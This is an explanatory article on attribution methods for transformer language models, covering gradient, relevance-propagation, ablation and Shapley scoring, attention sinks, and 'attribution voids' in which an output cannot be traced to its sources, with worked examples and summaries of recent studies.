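# Attribution voids in transformer models: what it means when an output cannot be traced to its sources

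## What does it mean to trace a model's output to its sources?

A language model takes a prompt and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Surrounding software picks one piece, appends it and runs the model again. Attribution methods work backwards from an output and give each source a score, called an attribution, for how much it contributed. A source can be a word of the prompt, a word the model has already generated, or a part inside the model.

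The scores leave a gap when every source scores close to zero, when the scores do not add up to the output, or when the credit falls on an internal part that has no name. "Attribution void" is a descriptive phrase for such a gap, not an established technical term. Knowing where an output could have come from helps explain how a void can arise. The possible sources depend on the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models.

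### One prompt, from text to answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed short factual prompts through two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). One prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", and the correct continuation is "Apple".

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in both models). The model replaces each token with a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through the layers, and each layer computes two updates for every token position and adds them to what is already there:

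$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the update from attention, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the update from the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes how well a "query" vector from the current token matches a "key" vector from each earlier token. The head then copies a "value" vector from each earlier token in proportion to the match. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likens the heads to routers. An MLP works within a single position. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, passes each resulting number (a neuron) through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

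After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token, "by", into one number, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, $p_w = e^{z_w} / \sum_v e^{z_v}$. If the model is working correctly, "Apple" gets the highest probability.

The prompt doesn't contain the word "Apple", so some part of the model must have added it. To find out where, Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the final position to the subject ("Beats Music") across a window of neighbouring layers. In the middle-to-upper layers, this reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers reduced it by 35–45%. They also projected the vector at the subject's last token onto the vocabulary to see which words scored highest. For "Iron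 Man", at layer 40 of GPT-2, these included Marvel, Ultron, Tony and Stark. In the upper layers of both models, close to half of the top 50 words for a subject also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about it, against about 4% for the averaged raw embeddings of the subject's tokens in GPT-2. Most of that enrichment came from the early MLP layers. Attention heads in higher layers then extracted the attribute specified by the rest of the sentence, a pattern the researchers saw in roughly 70% of predictions.

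Later findings change this account slightly. According to *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), recent work has found several mechanisms whose contributions add up, rather than a single route. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that the location also varies between models, with causal effects concentrated in early attention layers in Qwen-based models but not in the GPT family.

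### Prompt, earlier output, weights

To find an output's origin, we can look at the prompt and at the model's own earlier tokens. If a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", it computes the next token from "Beats Music is owned by Apple", so its first answer becomes part of its input. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, points out that every generated token is both an output and an input, which doesn't happen in a classifier that outputs a single label.

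Another source is the weights, the numbers in the model's matrices that training has fixed. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives an idealized account of how they supply a fact. In "Michael Jordan plays", an attention head brings "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", and the first matrix of an MLP combines the two into a *Michael Jordan* feature. (A feature is a direction in the model's activations, or a learned unit, that researchers take to stand for one concept.) The second matrix links that feature to others, such as *plays basketball*, in the simplest case through a single weight. The name in the prompt therefore triggers the recall of a fact stored in the weights.

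This creates a problem for any method that scores only the input. Such a method compares what the model does with one input to what it does, or would do, with another. The weights are the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference. The method will therefore attribute "basketball" to "Michael Jordan", which is right in the sense that another name would have produced another sport, but it cannot attribute any of the output to the association stored in the weights, which the output also depended on.

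There are two ways around this. One is to score the heads, neurons and features through which the weights act, because their activity does change from prompt to prompt. The other is to vary the weights. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the base model it was trained from, and searched for the weight changes responsible for its refusals. Restoring 1% of the weights to their earlier values was enough to remove refusals while preserving the model's capabilities. Strictly, this method credits a difference between two sets of weights rather than the weights themselves. A related field, described in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025), scores training examples to study how the weights came to be what they are. The direct test of an example's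 influence is to retrain the model without it.

### How the methods assign credit

Gradient methods measure how quickly the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. Write $f(x)$ for the output to be explained, usually the logit of the chosen token. The basic version, saliency, and its common variant, gradient times input, are

$$\text{saliency}_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right| \qquad\qquad \text{gradient} \times \text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

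A token's embedding has many coordinates, so saliency scores the token by the size of the whole gradient vector, and gradient times input scores it by the dot product of the gradient and the embedding. A single backward pass yields the scores for all tokens, so these methods take little compute. The drawback is that they explain the derivative of the logit and not the logit itself, as Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) put it in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. Integrated gradients refines these methods by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline (a reference input that stands for "no information") to the actual input.

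Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the logit and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. In a linear layer, each input neuron receives a share of the relevance in proportion to what it fed forward:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

where $z_i$ is the activity of the input neuron, $w_{ij}$ the weight to output neuron $j$, $z_j$ that neuron's total before the nonlinearity and $R_j$ the relevance it has received. The aim is conservation: the relevance in every layer should sum to the logit. Attention makes this awkward because it multiplies two computed quantities together. The usual LRP treatment holds the attention weights constant, so no credit reaches the queries and keys that determined where the head looked. A newer variant, AttnLRP, splits the credit for each product equally between its two factors, and queries and keys then receive their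 part. Both are simplifying assumptions, and Arras and colleagues note that even plain LRP sums exactly to the logit only when all the model's biases (constants that it adds regardless of input) are zero.

The most direct approach is ablation, which means removing or overwriting a token, running the model again, and taking the drop in the output as that token's score. This requires no calculus, but it takes one run per token, and the altered sentence may be unlike anything in the model's training data. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) report that the result also depends heavily on how much is removed at a time. In their image experiments, small grey patches gave scattered scores, and only larger ones highlighted the main subject.

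Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with combinations by averaging. For each token one takes every subset $S$ of the other tokens, measures how much the output changes when the token joins that subset, and forms a weighted average:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ tokens. Twenty tokens already have more than a million subsets, so practical tools estimate the average from a sample.

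The same ideas apply inside the model. A researcher can replace the output of one attention head with its value on a different prompt and see how the logit changes, which is called activation patching. Arora and colleagues class this as a causal intervention. Such interventions are trustworthy but require a separate run for each component. Gradients score all components in one pass but sometimes miss the ones that matter. Their own method belongs to a third group, which uses training to learn which components can be switched off without losing the behaviour. There is also a shortcut. The final vector in the residual stream is a sum of updates, so a researcher can calculate how much each head or MLP adds directly to the logit of "Apple". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how Chughtai and colleagues used this direct logit attribution on factual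 prompts. They found some heads that extract attributes of the subject regardless of which attribute the prompt requires, and others that promote answers of the right kind regardless of the subject.

### A case with nothing left over

Apart from saliency, these methods all agree when the model is linear, and a small example shows why. Take two tokens and shrink each embedding to one number, $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 1$. Let the model be

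$$f(x) = 2x_1 + 3x_2 = 11$$

The gradients are 2 and 3, so gradient times input gives the first token $4 \times 2 = 8$ and the second $1 \times 3 = 3$, for a total of 11. Ablation gives the same scores, since setting the first token to zero lowers the output from 11 to 3, a drop of 8, and setting the second to zero lowers it to 8, a drop of 3. Shapley values average what each token adds with and without the other token present, and the first adds 8 and the second adds 3 either way. LRP assigns the tokens 8/11 and 3/11 of the output, which is again 8 and 3. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also gives 8 and 3, because the gradient is the same everywhere. Ancona and colleagues proved that on any linear model, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP and ablation to zero each give a feature its weight times its value.

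The saliency scores are 2 and 3. They rank the second token first and do not sum to 11 because saliency describes the effect of a small further change, while the other scores describe what each token has contributed relative to zero. Ancona and colleagues call the first kind of attribution local and the second global.

If we add a bias of 5, the output becomes 16. The two tokens still receive 8 and 3, and the remaining 5 comes from the weights alone. Methods with a baseline remove this remainder by explaining only the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at zero, 16 − 5 = 11. A real transformer also has nonlinear functions in every layer, so the methods may no longer agree.

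### Faithful explanations, and sources that merely fit

When two methods disagree, the better one is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the interpretation looks to people. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this tool because highlighted punctuation would signal a wrong answer, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

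Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a test of whether an explanation is faithful, because people who could tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation. The remaining evidence is indirect, such as erasing the highest-scoring tokens and checking that the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that such proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation, so someone can always find an input on which it fails, and the useful question is how often and where it does.

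The word "attribution" is a second source of confusion. People who build search assistants use it for citing documents that back up an answer. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call a source corroborative if it supports the output and contributive if it influenced the output. (They had training data in mind for the second, but the distinction also applies to a prompt.) A source can be one without being the other. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin", and cites a document that says so. The model may have used the document, or it may have produced "Berlin" from its weights and attached the document afterwards, and the text would be identical. They define a citation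 as faithful only if the document was among those the model retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations failed to meet this definition.

That figure is probably not typical. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. They copied four words of the model's own answer into a passage it had not cited, ran it again, and checked whether the citation moved. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary. The citation moved in this way for 9–15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions and for about 3% on a set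 drawn from other web pages. The test shows that matching words can pull a citation away from a good source, but not where the answer came from, which could still have been the Ledger article.

Tracing an output is hardest in the ordinary case, where the document and the model's weights both contain the answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) found that existing methods for scoring the context fail when it overlaps with in-weight knowledge, the information a model stored during training. In these cases, the methods distinguish the two sources at close to chance. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the overlap by pairing questions in its dataset so that the model has only one of the two sources available when it answers.

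## What counts as an attribution void, and how often do they occur?

"Attribution void" has no standard definition. Here it means a case in which an attribution method finds no adequate source for an output. Whether an output counts as a void therefore depends on the method and on which sources it can score. A method that scores only prompt tokens may find no adequate source for an output that another method traces to a few attention heads.

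"Adequate" leaves room for judgement, but researchers can measure five forms of void. The scores may all be close to zero, or they may not sum to the change in the output. The method may also spread credit thinly over many sources, assign it to tokens without content, or assign it to an unlabelled internal remainder.

### A measure for each form

As before, $f(x)$ is the output to be explained. The score of source $i$ is $\phi_i$, and the output at the baseline is $f(x')$.

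For scores that are all near zero, the obvious measure is how many of them exceed a threshold. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanation methods for models that read documents, uses the fraction of features above a threshold, but it first rescales the scores relative to one another. Rescaling hides this kind of void. If we divide by the total, scores of 0.004, 0.003 and 0.003 become shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, exactly as scores of 4, 3 and 3 would. It is safer to compare the raw scores with the change they are meant to explain:

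$$\frac{\sum_i |\phi_i|}{|f(x) - f(x')|}$$

A ratio close to zero means the sources together received almost no credit. The scores must be in the same units as the output, which rules out saliency.

When the scores do not sum to the output change, the completeness residual, $f(x) - f(x') - \sum_i \phi_i$, measures the difference. If the logit rises by 10 from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and the scores $\phi_i$ sum to 7, the residual is 3.

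For tokens without content, the researcher draws up a list $C$ of such tokens and calculates their share of the credit:

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in C} |\phi_i|}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

The list would include the marker that opens every input, which often gets a lot of credit because attention heads tend to attend to it by default (an "attention sink"). Punctuation is harder to classify. If a prompt forbids commas, the word "commas" and the commas themselves matter a great deal, so no fixed list suits every prompt.

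The unnamed remainder appears in attribution graphs, which map how tokens and internal features influence one another and the output on one prompt. Error nodes hold the activity that the named features fail to reproduce. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses two scores from earlier work by Ameisen and Lindsey. The completeness score is the fraction of each node's incoming influence that comes from features or token embeddings rather than error nodes, with more weight on nodes that affect the logit more. One minus this score gives the size of the void. Despite its name, the completeness score is unrelated to the completeness residual. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only paths from the input to the logit that run entirely through features. On 300 test conversations, both scores rose as the conversations got longer, for reasons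 that remain unclear.

### Credit spread over many sources

The usual measure of spread is entropy. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, turn the scores into shares and take the entropy of the shares:

$$p_i = \frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|} \qquad\qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose four tokens have shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. The large share contributes $-0.85 \ln 0.85 \approx 0.14$ and each small one about 0.15, so the entropy is 0.59 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). Four equal shares give $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats, the maximum for four tokens. We can read the exponential of the entropy as an effective number of sources, which is 1.8 in the first case and 4 in the second.

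The maximum entropy for a prompt of $n$ tokens is $\ln n$, which rises from 3.9 at 50 tokens to 9.2 at 10,000. Raw entropies from prompts of different lengths are therefore not comparable. *DocXEval* normalizes the entropy to deal with this, while *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares only equal-length lists of the top-scoring items.

Another option is the Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality. It is 0.60 for the uneven shares above and 0 for the equal ones. It agrees with entropy in this example, but *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) found that concentration measures ranked image attribution methods in different orders. These measures also don't show where the credit lies, so a map focused on the main object and one focused on a few pixels of noise can get similar values.

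Combining explanations can also produce high entropy. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of two explanations with scores of (−1, 0) and (0, 1). In each, one feature gets all the credit, so the entropy is zero. Their average is (−0.5, 0.5), which has the highest entropy possible for two features.

In other cases the spread may accurately describe the model. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) divided the computation of ten models (7 to 14 billion parameters) into small operations, about five million for a 100-token input in a typical model, and looked for the smallest set that would reproduce the output. About 0.1% of the operations were enough to recover the most likely next token. With 1%, 40–60% of the probability mass was recovered, and each operation added after that made only a small difference. Less certain predictions and rarer words needed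 more operations.

A faithful method should therefore spread credit more widely on some outputs than on others. Even the 0.1% comes to about 5,000 operations, far too many to read through. However, Kervadec and colleagues chose the operations by the size of the vector each one adds, so some of the apparent density may come from choosing the wrong ones.

### Scores that cancel

A total of zero does not mean that nothing contributed. Take the model

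$$f(x) = 3x_1 - 3x_2$$

with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and a baseline of zero. The output is 0 at the baseline and 0 at the actual input. Gradient times input gives the first token +3 and the second −3, which sum to 0, so the completeness residual is also 0. Yet both tokens matter. Removing the first lowers the output by 3, and removing the second raises it by 3.

Someone who sees only the signed total for the sentence would conclude that the sentence had no effect. The absolute scores sum to 6 and give two equal shares of 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, so both sources remain visible. But absolute values lose the sign, so scores of +3 and +3 would produce the same entropy as +3 and −3. The signed scores and the absolute total are best kept together, particularly when adding up scores over a sentence or a vector's coordinates.

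### Failures of small Qwen3 models

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to counting voids on realistic tasks. It examined whether attribution could explain each of 926 failures by two small open models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, on four standard benchmarks.

Their method needs two tokens. The target is the first token at which the answer goes wrong, and the contrast token is an alternative that would have put it right. The quantity to explain is the difference between their logits:

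$$\Delta \ell = \ell(\text{target}) - \ell(\text{contrast})$$

Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out of their difference, leaving only what made the model prefer the wrong token. Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP to divide this difference among the input tokens and displayed the scores as a heatmap. Positive scores favour the wrong token and negative scores favour the right one.

One prompt asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style and forbade commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where " and" would have been acceptable. On the heatmap, the word "commas" in the instruction had no negative score, so it was not suppressing the comma. It had a clear negative score in the larger Qwen3-4B. Tan and colleagues count the smaller model's error as an explained failure of the type "underweighting relevant tokens", the most common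 type on all four benchmarks. A score near zero can therefore explain a failure if we know which token should have scored highly.

They sorted the failures into three outcomes:

- The heatmap shows what went wrong.
- The heatmap gives no clue, but an attribution graph does.
- Neither gives a clue.

The graph has one node for each token position at each layer and shows how credit passes between them. It helped explain the output for a prompt that told the model to repeat a request word for word and then suggest names for a tonic in double angle brackets. Qwen3-0.6B repeated the request but then kept copying and wrote "First", the next word of the prompt, instead of opening the brackets. The logit difference was 5.25, or odds of about 190 to 1. The heatmap gave "First" a large positive score and the brackets a substantial negative one, which didn't explain such a wide margin. In the graph,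 the brackets took the lead at layer 16, but "First" overtook them after making several large contributions between layers 18 and 23.

Tan and colleagues chart the share of each outcome. They write that the heatmap alone was enough in most cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, while a substantial fraction of the MATH failures remained unexplained. The sample sizes in their appendix allow a rough count of the unexplained cases. Annotators sorted cases by outcome, then sorted the explained ones by type of failure, so the difference between the two sample sizes is the number left unexplained.

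| Benchmark | What it tests | Model | Failures collected | Kept for analysis | No clue from heatmap or graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 20.8% | 3 of 21 |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks with tools | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0% | No count available |
| MATH | Mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7% | 11 of 16 |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6% | 17 of 53 |

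These counts are uncertain because most come from a first round of labelling, in which two annotators agreed on the outcome in 71% of cases for IFEval, 50% for MATH and 47% for EvalPlus. After discussing their definitions, they reached 88% agreement on another 34 EvalPlus cases, 10 of which had no explanation. Another part of the appendix assigns a type of failure to all 20 IFEval cases it covers, which would leave none unexplained. MATH has only 16 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 86%. Microsoft's *Debug-XAI* repository contains the study's code but no data, traces or prompts, so checking the shares requires generating new failures.

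The graph seems to have added little beyond the heatmap. The heatmap gave no clue in 23 of the 57 failures on the three benchmarks other than GAIA2. The first-round counts imply that the graph also gave no clue in about 21 of those 23, so it may have explained only about two.

### Why so many mathematics failures stayed unexplained

Tan and colleagues attribute the result on MATH to their graph being too coarse. In one problem, Qwen3-0.6B had written that $(1.0175)^{20}$ is approximately 1.4 and had to produce the next digit. The value is 1.41, but the model preferred "0" to "1". All the numbers it needed were already in the text, but it calculated the power incorrectly. Tan and colleagues suggest that finding the error may require tracing individual neurons.

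Each node in Tan and colleagues' graph stands for a whole vector, and its score is the sum of the signed scores of the vector's coordinates. Coordinates that favour the wrong digit can therefore cancel those that favour the right one. Tan and colleagues also delete any node with an absolute score below 0.01, so a node whose coordinates cancel would disappear from the graph. Whether this happened in the MATH failures is unknown, because they left the neuron-level analysis for later work. If it did, those voids are method artefacts, meaning that a source existed and the method missed it.

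In another MATH failure, the graph showed most of the attribution going instead to internal biases, especially the token that marks the start of the input, and very little going to the reasoning in the text. This would have been hard to see in the heatmaps because Tan and colleagues left special tokens out when they scaled the colours.

They also split the credit at the final position into a part from the opening marker, a part from other tokens, and a remainder they call "self bias". In the 23 failures without a heatmap clue, self bias made up about 73% of the credit in early layers, not counting the opening marker, and about half in middle and late layers. Some of this credit may still have a source in other tokens, because their formula counts whatever the final position carried over from the layer below as self bias, including anything it took from other tokens in earlier layers.

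"No clue" is also a human judgement, and the top-scoring tokens can affect the output even when people can't see why. Tan and colleagues tested this by masking the highest-scoring tokens in 60 failures drawn at random from all four benchmarks. The model stopped producing its wrong token in every case, after 1.7 tokens were masked on average. With plain gradient scores, the test succeeded in 97% of cases and took 3.7 masked tokens on average. The sample almost certainly included some unexplained failures, so in those the heatmap had highlighted tokens that the output depended on, but it didn't show how the model got from those tokens to the error. However, the test has no control in which random tokens are masked, and a model can stop producing one wrong token without producing the right one.

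In the same comparison, the ten highest-scoring content tokens held 52% of the credit on average with AttnLRP and 44% with gradients. Roughly half the credit therefore fell outside those ten tokens, even though masking one or two tokens usually changed the output.

### How the filter affects the estimate

Tan and colleagues analysed only about a fifth of the failures they collected. The main reason is a strict rule for contrast tokens. Substituting the contrast token had to make the model go on to a correct answer. About two thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2 dropped out because no token met this condition. On EvalPlus, the largest loss (43%) came earlier, when the researchers couldn't identify the first wrong token. They also removed answers that never ended and cases with a logit difference of 1 or less, where the model only slightly preferred the wrong token. (The published losses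 at each stage do not quite match the final rates. On IFEval they would leave 13.5% of failures, not 20.8%.)

The filter makes the remaining cases easier to interpret, since each has a clear mistake and a known correction. But it also selects failures that a single token can repair, and usually excludes cases where the model makes several small errors in a row or cannot solve the problem even after a correction. Those failures are probably harder to explain, so the true share of voids is likely higher than in the sample.

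These data are not enough to determine how much higher the rate is. On EvalPlus, 17 of the 53 cases that passed the filter had no explanation, and the other 217 failures were never analysed. Voids would make up 6% of the failures on that benchmark if attribution could explain all 217, and 87% if it could explain none.

Tan and colleagues checked whether the choice of contrast token matters. They tried three alternative pairs for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring tokens stayed the same. This suggests that the rule could be relaxed, but all 12 failures already had a valid pair, so we still don't know what attribution would find in the failures that the filter removed. The study also covers only wrong answers, and voids could be just as common in correct outputs, or much less common.

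The other estimate is informal. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built attribution graphs from named features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger commercial model by Anthropic. They report that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as a biased sample of successes. The other three quarters are not all voids, since a graph can include many named sources and still be too tangled to follow. We also can't compare this fraction with the results for Qwen3, because Lindsey and colleagues chose prompts that interested them, while Tan and colleagues chose mistakes that one token could fix.

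## Was the attribution asked about the right sources?

Some voids arise only because the researcher asked about the wrong sources. For example, if a model repeats a name from its own previous sentence, a method that scores only the prompt may give every prompt word a low score.

### Five choices behind every score

Nguyen argues that attribution scores for a generative model have no fixed meaning until the researcher has made five choices, which together form an "Attribution Contract":

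- the score to explain, such as a token's logit or its probability
- what to hold fixed, meaning text that the model still reads but that the method does not vary
- the output to explain, which can be one token or a whole passage
- the generation process (most models write from left to right, but diffusion language models refine a whole draft in several rounds)
- the sources that may receive credit

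In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black." as "Le chien est noir." If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", integrated gradients gives most of it to "Le chien est", because those words help to predict what comes next. If we hold the French words fixed and credit only the prompt, most of the credit goes to "black". We could also explain the whole French sentence at once, again crediting only the prompt.

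None of these results is wrong. But someone who looked only at the first result to find where the meaning of "noir" came from would see credit on three French words and little on "black", and might mistake this for a void.

### Credit on the model's own words

Nguyen tested how much the choice of sources matters by running integrated gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, as it answered 120 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Each answer was at most 16 tokens long. All earlier tokens could receive credit, and the baseline replaced their embeddings with zeros.

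| Source | Average share of absolute credit |
|---|---|
| Template tokens (markers that software adds around each turn) | 36% |
| The model's own earlier tokens | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
| The system prompt (standing instructions before the question) | 10% |

The question received a quarter of the credit, less than the words the model had just written. Its share is probably smaller in longer answers, where there is more generated text to receive credit.

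### Why the opening marker gets so much

Much of the template tokens' share went to the marker that opens the input, an attention sink. The term comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which averaged attention over 256 inputs of 4,096 tokens. In all but the two lowest layers, the last token often gave more than half its attention to the first token.

A common explanation, according to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is that softmax forces each head's attention weights to sum to 1, so the weight must go somewhere even when no token is relevant. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the opening marker. The marker's value vector is very small, so attending to it adds almost nothing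 to the residual stream and effectively switches the head off. Barbero and colleagues argue that this is useful because it limits how much tokens mix, and too much mixing in a deep model would make their vectors hard to tell apart.

A method that credits the marker can be faithful. Barbero and colleagues trained a model of about 120 million parameters with the marker always in first place. When they removed it, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, so the model depended heavily on a token that carries no information about the text. But the marker is the same in every prompt, so it can't explain why the model gave one answer rather than another. Nguyen's zero baseline removes the marker along with everything else, so some of the marker's credit probably reflects the damage from losing the sink. Leaving the marker at its real value in the baseline would keep that damage out of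 the scores.

A sink can also form on an ordinary word. When Barbero and colleagues trained a model without a fixed opening marker, about 65% of its heads used the first token as a sink, whether or not that token was a marker. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) describes the first token as acting like a bias. If a prompt to such a model begins with "Paris", the word may get credit because of its position, and a list of tokens without content would miss this because "Paris" would not be on it.

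### Changes in the ranking

Nguyen next held the model's earlier tokens fixed and credited only the prompt. This changed the order of the prompt tokens as well as removing the 29% from the total. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.63 (1 would mean the same order), and on average only 56% of the top five tokens stayed the same.

The choice of score had a similar effect. The rank correlation was 0.57 between the logit and the log-probability, 0.62 between the logit and the probability, and 0.47 between the log-probability and the probability. This may seem odd, because a word's log-probability rises whenever its probability does. The gradients show why the scores can differ:

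$$\nabla \log p_w = \nabla z_w - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v \qquad\qquad \nabla p_w = p_w \nabla \log p_w$$

Here $z_w$ is the logit of word $w$ and $p_w$ is its probability. An input that raises every logit equally gets credit for the logit but none for the log-probability, because the two terms cancel. A researcher could therefore find a void with one score and a clear source with the other. The second equation shows that the gradients of the probability and the log-probability differ at a given input only by the factor $p_w$, so plain gradients would rank the tokens identically for both. Integrated gradients averages over a path along which $p_w$ changes, so attributing the probability instead of the log-probability gives more weight to the points where $p_w$ is higher.

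Some of the disagreement may be numerical noise. OLMoE sends each token to a few of many expert sub-networks, and Nguyen found that this routing makes integrated gradients unreliable on the model. The results also all come from short answers and a single attribution method.

There is no single correct score to attribute. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) takes gradients of a chosen logit, the whole predicted distribution and the model's confidence. In tests that removed tokens with high attribution scores, the distribution and confidence versions beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. But a researcher who wants to know why the model chose a particular word may still need the logit version.

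### A hallucinated summary

Suppose a model summarizes a document and includes a false detail that isn't in it. An attribution map for the false word gives most of the credit to the words just before it in the summary and very little to the document. The map shows which tokens helped to predict the next one. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading such a map as an answer to a question about the prompt, and so concluding that the document played no part.

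The mistake affects which remedy one chooses. If the model drifted from the document as it wrote, the remedy may be to change how it generates text, whereas a misleading passage in the document needs to be fixed. Nguyen proposes rerunning the attribution with the summary so far held fixed and assigning credit only to the document.

This is a better question to ask, but the answer can still miss the document's role. For example, a document might mention a company's office in Zurich, and the summary might describe "a Swiss firm based in Geneva". Suppose the model wrote "Swiss" because of "Zurich", and then "Geneva" because of "Swiss". Once "Swiss" is fixed, "Zurich" may add little, so its score for "Geneva" stays low even though the error began there. Nguyen notes that the scores in this setting measure only what the prompt contributes given the text already written.

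The problem is much larger in models that reason at length before they answer. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B find several facts in a long text, and used AttnLRP to explain its correct answers. The reasoning's share of the credit rose from about 80% to over 90% as the reasoning grew longer. They also ranked only the input tokens and measured what share of the relevant ones were in the top 10%. That share fell from 26% to below 10%, which is no better than a random order. Leaving the reasoning out of the ranking was therefore not enough to recover the sources.

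Attributing an output to the model's reasoning is still right for some purposes. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) treats "thought attribution" as a separate task, in which the goal is to identify which of the model's thoughts led to its final response.

### Passing credit back to the prompt

To find a source that influenced the output through generated text, a method has to trace that text back to what it depended on. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) proposes CAGE, a framework that does this with the scores of any existing attribution method. Its graph contains only pieces of text, with no internal features. For each generated token, CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total, so that the credit given to all earlier tokens sums to 1. It then passes the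 credit on generated tokens back to the tokens they depended on, until all of it reaches the prompt.

In the Geneva example, suppose "Geneva" gets 0.9 of its credit from "Swiss" and 0.1 directly from "Zurich", and "Swiss" gets 0.8 from "Zurich" and 0.2 from other words in the document. The total credit for "Zurich" is

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.82$$

Earlier methods, which Walker and Ewetz call row attribution, discard the credit on generated tokens and would report only the 0.1. For a whole text, with the direct shares in a matrix $A$, the calculation is

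$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term contains direct influence, the second contains influence through one intermediate token, and so on.

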